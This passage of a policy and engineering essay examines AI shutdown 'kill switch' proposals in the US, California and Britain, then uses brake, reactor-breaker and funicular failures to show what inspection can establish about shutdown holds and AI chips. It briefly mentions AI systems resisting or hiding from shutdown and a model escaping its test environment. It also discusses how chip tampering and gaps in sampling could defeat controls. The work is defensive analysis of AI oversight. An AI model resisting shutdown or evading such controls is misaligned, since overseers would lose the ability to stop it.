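The bill doesn't specify how the capability should work. A company could comply by using a shutdown command that runs on its own servers, even if the model had access to those servers. The bill's list of incidents includes an AI system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down, or hiding its actions from a shutdown mechanism, but the bill doesn't require a hold that such a system can't reach. The Department of Homeland Security could address this in the detailed rules it would write or the voluntary standards it would publish for shutting systems down.

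The bill also does not require regular testing of the capability. The department would verify a shutdown after ordering one, by audit or on-site inspection. A company that discovered a technical defect would have 30 days to correct it before it counted as a violation, which is a long time for a safeguard that may be needed at any time.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The term includes interference, concealment, any loss of control over the system, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. Advanced hacking ability alone isn't a covered incident, so the power might not have applied to the Anthropic models.

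Even the OpenAI incident doesn't fit the definition neatly, because the definition excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing" and the incident began in a test. The better reading is probably that a test ends when the model leaves its controlled environment, but a company's lawyers might disagree. They might also argue that the law doesn't apply to a model still in testing, because it has no outside users and earned nothing the year before. The bill lets the department revise these definitions, and the department would be wise to start with this one.

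Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider a stop order, which would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The stop therefore continues by default, as with a brake. But the bill doesn't set out what a company must show before it may restart, and the office that ordered the stop also judges the first appeal. The protections against political misuse are a duty to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, a report to Congress, and the court review.

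A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year. If it earned more than that from the model, stopping would cost it more than the fine. The government could also sue, and a court order would be harder to treat as a business expense.

### California and Britain

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's order on September 18, 2026. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including the kill switch. The order directed a state agency to advise by mid-November on the feasibility of several measures, but it doesn't itself require a switch. One of the measures is a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation verifying the switch's efficacy "on an ongoing basis".

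That phrase is the closest any of these proposals comes to the third test. A verifier who took "efficacy" seriously would have to ask whether the model could block the switch, which might lead to a requirement for independence. The verifiers don't exist yet, and California has given the agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for organisations applying to become one.

The recommendations came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's summary, companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost adds that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to act, and that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down. Developers would also have 48 hours to report a critical incident, down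 from 15 days. A demonstration is better evidence than a promise, but a cooperative model would let any demonstration succeed, so the test would be more informative if someone acted as a hostile model. Neither account mentions a hold outside the model's reach. The legislature would have to turn the recommendations into law, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on shutdown authority.

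In early September, members of Britain's House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. As a last resort, these would have included switching off a whole data centre, according to the headline of a Russian news report, Antipov (2026), *Британия хочет красную кнопку для ИИ*. As the press described it, the proposal was for a legal power to order a stop, not a rule about how the stop must work.

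The UK government rejected the idea within days. It reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere or somebody developed the same system abroad, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which cites the BBC. Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), a Slovenian report, notes that Parliament had yet to vote and that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, understood the decision, because one country's switch would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of the companies and the whole infrastructure.

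This argument is good for models that run in the United States, but much weaker for a model in a British data centre, where opening the breakers would stop the model whether or not other countries had a similar law. The government seems to have addressed only the first case, which is the harder one.

The UK government then chose inspection over shutdown. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, tabled on 19 October, meant to help the government find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that the new clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Knowing more about incidents would at least improve the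 estimate of p. Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026) records that the House of Commons was voting on the Lords' changes to the bill in late November.

### Who can reach the switch

The American and Californian proposals are addressed mainly to the company that develops or sells the model. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that this company may not control the means of shutting it down. They divide possible interventions into levels, from chips and buildings up to networks and software, and assign each level one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control to carry out a shutdown.

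Every level has precise and blunt options. On a network, for example, the owner can block one address or cut the connections between many. Feldgoise and colleagues list four responses to a criminal who misuses a commercial model: blocking the criminal's address, restricting access to the model, blocking the software that lets the model act, and disconnecting chips. The model's developer could restrict access in minutes. The other steps may be up to a network carrier, another software company or the owner of a data centre.

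An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would go only to a covered company. It wouldn't reach a carrier, a landlord who only rents out space and power, or the mid-sized firm in the Brown University scenario, which runs someone else's model and earns far less than $500 million from it. A law aimed at the physical hold would have to name the people on site at the breakers and make sure they can be reached by phone.

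Feldgoise and colleagues also ask how anyone would verify that an intervention had worked. A crane driver only has to look at the hook, but if an agent may have left programs on other companies' machines, the officials who ordered the stop would have to rely on reports from each owner, and perhaps on several weeks in which nothing happened.

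## What inspection can establish about a brake and about a chip

To pass the third test, a hold has to be simple enough for an inspector to examine every part that matters. A disc brake nearly meets this standard, but a modern chip falls far short, partly because of its size and partly because the most thorough ways of looking inside one destroy it. Even simple machines have failed soon after someone approved them, and a hold made of steel and copper could fail in the same ways.

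### What a brake inspector checks

An inspector with a calliper, a set of feeler gauges (metal strips of known thickness) and a test weight can check most of what determines a brake's torque:

| Check | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lining thickness | Enough material remains to last until the next inspection | Friction, which a film of oil can reduce without changing the thickness |
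| Air gap between armature and coil | The coil can still open the brake, and the springs haven't extended too far | Whether the springs have weakened |
| Springs | The disc gets the clamping force in the design | Cracks too small to see |
| Free movement of armature and disc | Nothing sticks when the current stops | How the brake behaves when hot |
| Proof load | The whole brake holds a known weight on that day | How long it will go on doing so |

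A proof load is usually somewhat heavier than the rated load because a weakened brake can still hold the rated load. The two-tonne load in the earlier example needed 73.6 newton-metres, and the brake was designed to give 92. Suppose a slightly greasy lining lowers the coefficient of friction from 0.35 to 0.30. The brake now gives about 79 newton-metres, so it would hold two tonnes but slip under two and a half. OSHA's crane rule limits test loads to 125 percent of the rated load unless the manufacturer recommends more, so a test at that limit takes a brake built to the 125 percent minimum to its full rated torque.

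The test weight can't replace the other checks, because it tests friction and spring force only in combination. A brake whose springs had lost a tenth of their force would still pass if the lining's coefficient was 0.40 that day. If the coefficient later returned to 0.35, the brake's torque would fall to 83 newton-metres with no visible change.

A test with a motionless weight shows only whether the brake can hold a load. To test whether the brake can stop a moving load, the inspector has to let the load move. The California Department of Industrial Relations requires a hoist brake to have enough thermal capacity for how often the hoist operates.

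Inspecting a brake doesn't take long, and the brake goes back into service afterwards, so a factory can have every brake inspected rather than just a sample. The weak point is that the checklist may be incomplete. An inspector who looks only at the brake may miss a fault in whatever triggers it, or a clamp that stops it from closing, as one did at Mottarone.

### The breakers at Salem

In February 1983, two circuit breakers at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed to open when they were needed to shut down a reactor. In a reactor of Salem's type, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. Opening either breaker cuts the current to the magnets, and the rods drop into the core under their own weight and shut the reactor down. Like the engagement of a spring-applied brake, this shutdown needs no power.

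On 25 February, with the reactor at 12 percent power, the protection system detected a low water level in a steam generator and signalled both breakers to open, but neither did. An operator tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds later, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The same two breakers had also failed on 22 February. An operator had tripped the reactor by hand then too, and the investigation focused on why the operator had done so and missed the failure of the automatic trip.

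The cause was a sticking latch in each breaker's undervoltage attachment, the device that trips the breaker when its coil loses current. In an early evaluation, the NRC found that every possible contributor was related to age, and in a later summary it attributed the problem to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The plant had serviced these breakers in January because a breaker at Salem's other reactor had failed that month. The NRC found that the work orders classed the job as not safety related, so it needed no quality-assurance review.

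This case is a problem for the data-centre power hold described earlier, which relies on undervoltage releases, the part that stuck at Salem. Each Salem breaker also had a shunt trip, which is less fail-safe, but the automatic signal didn't go to it. The manual switch operated both devices, which is presumably why it worked. The NRC later had plants of this type connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. A data centre could copy this cheaply by fitting both devices to each breaker and testing them separately, because a test that fires both at once wouldn't show that one had seized.

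Some reviewers questioned whether extra equipment was the right answer. An NRC task force proposed adding a diverse shutdown system, one that works on a different principle, to Westinghouse reactors. At a meeting recorded by the NRC, W. Kerr noted that the task force itself had traced the failure to poor maintenance and management, and asked how the fix matched the problem. His question is fair, because a crew that neglects one system may also neglect a second. But a second system with different parts would probably not wear out in the same way at the same time, so it would still help while management improved.

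### The Glória funicular

The Glória funicular in Lisbon had two cars joined by an underground cable, which ran round a wheel at the top of the hill so that each car balanced the other. On 3 September 2025 the cable came away from the upper car just after the cars set off. That car ran down the hill, derailed on a bend and hit a building, killing sixteen people.

Routine inspection could not have shown the damage. According to GPIAAF's *Nota Informativa Abertura de Investigação* (2025), a first note from Portugal's accident investigators, the cable gave way inside its attachment under the car, which nobody can see into without taking it apart. The records showed a visual inspection that morning with no faults found. The Portugal News (2025) summarises the investigators' preliminary report, which found evidence that staff hadn't done that day's checks within the times they logged, and that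 the records in general didn't match the work. Accurate records would still not have exposed the break, because none of the scheduled inspections could reach it, though the investigators couldn't rule out that the visible part of the cable nearby had shown some sign of damage.

Portugal Resident's *Not fit to take passengers* reports that the strands had broken gradually. The cable had been in use for 337 of a permitted 600 days. Its nominal breaking load was 662 kilonewtons, and a full car on that slope pulls with about 30, so the cable would very likely have passed a proof load test on the day it was installed. An inspector who dismantled the attachment a few weeks before the accident might have seen broken strands.

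The cable was also the wrong one. It wasn't certified for carrying passengers or suitable for the swivels at its ends. But identical cables had earlier lasted 601 days on the same line without an accident, so the investigators couldn't say whether the wrong cable contributed to the break, though they were certain that other factors had. RTP's *Elevador da Glória. Relatórios de auditoria externa confirmam desconformidades nos cabos* (2026) reports that external auditors later found the same lack of certification on all four of the Lisbon lifts they examined. The auditors found no evidence that anyone had tested Glória's last cable magnetically. Magnetic testing can detect broken wires inside a rope, but it works less well close to an end fitting, so it might have missed this break. On another of the funiculars, Bica, an inspection in 2022 had found corrosion, and someone had just painted over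 it, which is worse than leaving it alone because the paint can hide the corrosion from the next inspector.

The brakes matter more to anyone designing a hold. Glória's main brake pressed shoes against steel rails in the cable slot, and a hand brake pressed blocks against the wheels. The main brake was designed to engage automatically if the cable went slack or the power was lost, and a device at the top wheel would cut the power if the cable stopped pulling on it. On paper, this design comfortably passes the first test.

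GPIAAF found that the power cut-off had worked and that the driver had quickly applied both brakes. The brakes were too weak to stop a car without the other car as a counterweight. Each car weighed about 14 tonnes empty, and the slope averaged 18 percent. There were 27 people in the upper car and 33 in the lower one. Assuming 70 kilograms per person, the cars differed by 420 kilograms, so the net pull was only about 730 newtons while the cable held. Without the cable, the pull on the upper car was about 27,600 newtons, nearly 38 times as much.

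The brakes probably slowed the car. A car running freely would have passed 80 kilometres an hour by the bend, but the preliminary report gives the speed at first impact as 41 to 49, revised from about 60 in the September note. The derailment itself may account for some of the difference between the free-running speed and the impact speed.

In the news report *Fatal Lisbon funicular crash linked to faulty cable and maintenance failures*, Gil Pires and Fisayo-Bambi (2025) say instead that cutting the power disabled the main brake. This contradicts GPIAAF's description, in which a power cut applies that brake at full force. GPIAAF's account deserves more weight, but it was early, and the investigators had not yet confirmed whether the slack-cable trigger had worked. Portugal's public prosecution service, the Ministério Público, says it has since commissioned studies of how well the brakes gripped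 the rails and wheels. Executive Digest's *Acidente/Elevador* (2026) reports that the final report has been delayed until the end of March 2027, so all of this remains provisional.

### One fault, several safeguards

Glória is a clear example of a common-cause failure. The brakes that appeared to back up the funicular's cable could stop the cars only while the cable balanced them. GPIAAF concluded that the brakes were not a redundant safeguard against losing the cable. Suppose a cable fails once in 10,000 years and the brakes fail to hold on one occasion in 1,000. If these failures were independent, a runaway would happen once in 10 million years. Because the brakes could not hold the cars after any cable failure, the rate in this example is once in 10,000 years.

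Salem's breakers didn't depend on each other, but they had the same design and age and had been neglected in the same way. Shared weaknesses like these raise the chance of both failing together more than people tend to expect. If each breaker fails on one demand in 1,000, and only 5 percent of those failures come from a cause that affects both, the pair will fail together about once in 20,000 demands. If their failures were completely independent, the pair would fail together once in a million demands.

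Inspecting each part separately would not have revealed the problem at Glória. The brakes could have had new shoes, correct clearances and no leaks, and still been too weak. The funicular needed a proof-load test with the cable detached. Staff could have held an empty car on the slope with a winch, applied the brakes and slackened the winch's rope. The BBC's *Lisbon funicular crash initial report reveals litany of failings* reports that nobody had tested the emergency brake system before the crash, and that investigators now want all such brakes reviewed to see if they can stop a car whose cable has failed.

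A useful way to test any hold is to list everything it depends on and then try it with each of those things missing. For a data-centre breaker, the list might include the control supply, the building's network and the console. For a chip that stops unless permission is renewed, it would include the random-number generator and the secrecy of the signing key.

RTP's *GPIAAF formalizou recomendações de segurança aceites por Carris e IMT* (2026) reports that the investigators also recommended that Carris, the operator, review how it buys, accepts and fits safety-critical parts. A company buying chips likewise has to find out whether the part it received is the part it ordered, and it can't do that by reading the label.

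### Sixteen cases and 2¹²⁸

Some electronic circuits are as easy to check as a brake. For example, a circuit that controls whether a brake may open might have four on-off inputs: a stop button, a guard switch, a key and a supply monitor. If the circuit has no memory, its output depends only on the present state of these inputs, which have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. The brake should open in exactly one of them. A technician can test all 16 in a few minutes.

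Each extra bit of input or memory doubles the number of cases. Adding an eight-bit counter to the circuit raises the total to 4,096, which an automatic tester can still check easily. A 128-bit input has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values. At a trillion tests a second, trying them all would take about 11 billion billion years. The security blocks in Petrie's chips check a signature on a 128-bit random number, so nobody can test them this way.

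Even the 16-case test is complete only if the circuit has no memory. A sealed component could pass the first thousand tests and behave differently afterwards. If the circuit consists of a few relays and wires, an inspector can see that it has nowhere to store a count. Exhaustive testing therefore works best on devices that somebody can also look inside.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies this idea in *Branch Technical Position 7-19*, its guidance for reviewing digital safety systems. The guidance mainly addresses the danger that the same software error could disable several redundant channels at once. Normally a plant has to analyse that possibility and show that some different means would still protect the reactor. The 2012 version exempts a device simple enough for engineers to have tested every possible combination of inputs and every sequence of internal states, checking the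 output each time. Later versions keep a similar exemption.

A circuit with a handful of logic gates can qualify for the exemption, but a processor that runs a program almost never will, because its memory gives it far too many states to test. The exemption also covers only errors in the logic. Salem's breakers contained no software, and a complete test of their logic would not have detected that a latch was slowly wearing out.

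It can still help to split a complicated hold into parts. In a security block, the gate that enables the chip's work is small enough to test exhaustively on its own. The signature check is too large to test that way, so it needs another kind of evidence.

### Looking at a chip

An inspector can compare a crane with its plans, but photographing a chip and comparing it with its drawings is difficult because the chip has so many parts. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and someone who looked at one per second would need about 2,500 years to see them all.

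A microscope and a computer are faster, but still slow. The H100 measures about 814 square millimetres. With pixels 5 nanometres across, a picture of one layer would have roughly 33 trillion pixels, and a microscope that recorded 10 million pixels a second would take 38 days to capture it. A chip also has many layers, with the transistors at the bottom and a dozen or more levels of wiring above them. Photographing fifteen layers would take about 19 months and destroy the chip, because the laboratory has to strip away each layer to photograph the next.

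In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner and colleagues tested how well such a comparison works. They used four chips from different manufacturing generations and the chips' design files. One team made 40 small changes to the files. The other photographed the chips with an electron microscope and looked for places where they didn't match the altered files.

The comparison detected 37 of the 40 changes, including every one on the 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre chips. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, the most modern of the four. The comparison also gave about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers assemble into a chip.

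This result is encouraging for older chips. One false alarm for every 3,000 cells is few enough to check by hand on a small circuit. At that rate, a security block of 9,000 gates would produce about three, but a large AI chip would produce more than a million if it has around 4 billion cells. The H100 also belongs to a generation its makers call 4-nanometre, several steps beyond the one where the misses began. Better microscopes and cleaner laboratories would help, as Puschner and colleagues expected, but it would be unwise to assume that the detection rate of 37 out of 40 carries over.

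Some alterations barely show in images of a chip. Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon could weaken a random-number generator while leaving all the visible wiring as designed. The altered generator still passed its built-in tests. Other researchers found a year later that a suitable electron-microscope technique could make such changes visible, but a comparison of wiring alone would miss them. This matters for Petrie's main design, whose blocks would accept an old licence again if their random numbers started to repeat.

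Methods that leave the chip intact are improving. In 2023 the hardware designer Andrew Huang showed that infrared light passes through silicon well enough to photograph some chips from the back while they are still on the circuit board. The pictures don't show individual transistors, but they do show the position and size of large groups of circuits, which limits how much extra logic somebody could have hidden. X-rays can show much finer detail. In 2024 Aidukas and colleagues used them to reach a resolution of 4 nanometres, but on a fragment a few thousandths of a millimetre across. Covering a whole AI chip would take tens of millions of such fragments.

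### How many chips to take apart

Inspecting a chip closely destroys it, so an inspector has to examine a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Petrie recommends that auditors take apart and photograph a statistical sample of finished chips.

Suppose 1 percent of a very large batch has an alteration, and an examination always finds it. The chance that one random chip is clean is 0.99, and the chance that n chips are all clean is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip, the inspector needs

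0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which gives n = 299. Rarer alterations need larger samples:

| Share of chips altered | Chips to examine for a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If each examination caught an alteration only 37 times in 40, the sample would have to grow from 299 chips to 323. At $30,000 each, 299 chips would cost about $9 million, which a government could afford. Microscope time is the larger obstacle, because at 19 months a chip, 299 chips would keep one microscope busy for more than 450 years. Auditors would therefore probably photograph only selected areas, and an attacker would prefer to alter the others.

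How useful the sample is depends on who might have altered the chips and how many they need. A factory makes chips by projecting light through stencils called masks. Anyone who alters a mask alters every chip made with it, so an inspector would only need to examine one. The main adversary in Petrie's paper wants at least 10,000 usable chips. If these came from a production run of a million, they would make up at least 1 percent of it, and a random sample of 299 would probably include one.

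Two eight-chip servers can already run a large model. If their 16 chips were the only altered ones in a million, an inspector would have to destroy about 171,000 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a large secret project but almost useless against a small one.

The sample also has to be random. The calculation is invalid if the manufacturer picks the chips or knows in advance which ones will go to the laboratory. Even with a random sample, the chips that run AI models are ones that nobody has taken apart.

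Ansari argues for a more modest standard that suits these limits, under which hardware for governing AI should make tampering evident but need not make it impossible. International nuclear inspectors similarly rely on seals and a good chance of catching cheats. A 95 percent chance of exposure would probably deter a company or a government with a reputation to lose, but it would do less to deter a criminal group. It also doesn't help if the first sign of an altered chip is a model that keeps running after its licence has expired.

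### What a proof covers

A formal proof can cover cases that testing can't reach. It is a mathematical argument that a design has some property for every possible input, written in enough detail that a small program, called a proof checker, can verify each step. Petrie recommends formal proofs for eliminating logical errors.

The counter in a security block gives a simple example. Let N be the number of operations the block has performed since power-on, L the number of licences it has accepted, a the allowance that each licence adds, and A the allowance it has left. Then at every moment

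N + A = a · L

At power-on, N, A and L are all zero, so the equation N + A = a · L holds. When the block accepts a licence, L rises by one and A rises by a, so both sides grow by a. When it performs an operation, N rises by one and A falls by one, so neither side changes. The block works only while A is above zero, so A can't become negative. N therefore can't exceed a · L, the number of operations its licences allow, however long the block runs and in whatever order licences and operations occur.

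Proving that the signature check is correct is much harder, and such proofs used to take a lot of labor. In 2009, Klein and colleagues proved the correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, including the time they spent developing their methods.

In 2026, AI models wrote machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics, so writing proofs very likely takes much less effort than it used to. The same is reasonable to expect for hardware, where many of the proofs are long and tedious rather than deep. There is much less public evidence of how much effort chip makers have saved, and the saving would apply to only one part of the job. If proofs once took half the effort of verifying a safety circuit, eliminating that work would reduce the total by half.

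Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. This is especially useful when the circuit is meant to stop an AI. However, the statement being proved may be incomplete. If it left out the requirement that the allowance starts at zero, a block that powered on with a month's allowance would satisfy it, and the checker would accept the proof. People still have to read the statement carefully and check for omissions. The statement is a few lines long for the counter, but may be thousands of lines for a whole chip.

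The proof is also about a design, which is translated from a written description into logic gates, then into a layout, and then into masks before the factory makes the chip. Programs can check the earlier translations. Once the chip is made, only physical inspection can show whether it matches the design.

Even a perfect copy can violate the proof's assumptions. The argument above holds only if the counter changes in just two ways. A laser pulse can change it in a third way by flipping one of its bits, and then the equation no longer holds. Heat, age and a poor power supply may also flip bits by accident. Similarly, an engineer could have proved that Glória's brakes would always stop the cars, but only by assuming that the cable stayed attached.

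### Open designs and varied blocks

Publishing a design lets people outside the company look for errors. Ansari says that Petrie and several colleagues recommend open designs such as OpenTitan or Caliptra for the security processor in their sealed-enclosure scheme. Both are designs for the small circuit that a chip relies on first when it starts up. Rival governments could each commission their own review and proofs, so they wouldn't need to trust the manufacturer's.

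Publishing a chip's design does not by itself let a customer confirm that the finished chip matches it. A customer who downloads a program can compute a short fingerprint of the file and compare it with the published one, but chips have no such fingerprint. An open design does make photographs of a chip more useful, since an independent laboratory can compare them with the design.

Using several different designs for the blocks on one chip, as Petrie suggests, would limit the harm from an error in any one of them, but by less than the number of designs suggests, because the designs are likely to share some errors. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, partly because people found the same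 parts of the problem difficult. Four teams designing security blocks from one specification would probably also make some of the same mistakes, and all four would reproduce any mistake in the specification.

All the blocks on a chip also come from the same factory. Petrie wants auditors to check the physical layout for routes that bypass the blocks. The blocks might take up only 0.5 percent of the chip's area, but an inspector has to check the other 99.5 percent too, because a single route around the blocks would make them ineffective.

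### Leaving the chip out

The simplest way to deal with a chip that nobody can check is to avoid relying on it. If the racks get power only through a hand-closed breaker, the chips inside will stop when it opens, whatever errors or alterations they contain. The inspector then needs to check only the breaker, its releases, its padlock and the cables, all of which a competent electrician can examine. The same approach works for robots. If a key-operated contact cuts the brake coil's current and the motor's power, the inspector doesn't need to check the computer that plans the arm's movements.

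For this to work, the trusted part must contain no chips. Many modern breakers have a small processor that measures the current and decides when to trip. That processor can stay if it can only open the breaker. If it can also block the opening or close the breaker again, the inspector has to check it too. The inspector also has a chip to check if a key switch only sends a signal to a program, as the one in the Triton attack seems to have done.

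A breaker's remaining weakness is that it can seize while it sits closed and unused, as happened at Salem. Regular tests limit how long such a fault can go unnoticed. If a latch seizes on average once in 100 years and is tested every year, a new fault stays hidden for six months on average, so the breaker has about a 1 in 200 chance of failing when someone needs it. Monthly tests reduce that chance to about 1 in 2,400. A second release of a different type would reduce it further, but by less than if the two failed independently, because the same technician will probably oil both.

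Staff should also record which release opened the breaker, in both tests and real trips. Such a record would have revealed the failure at Salem three days earlier.
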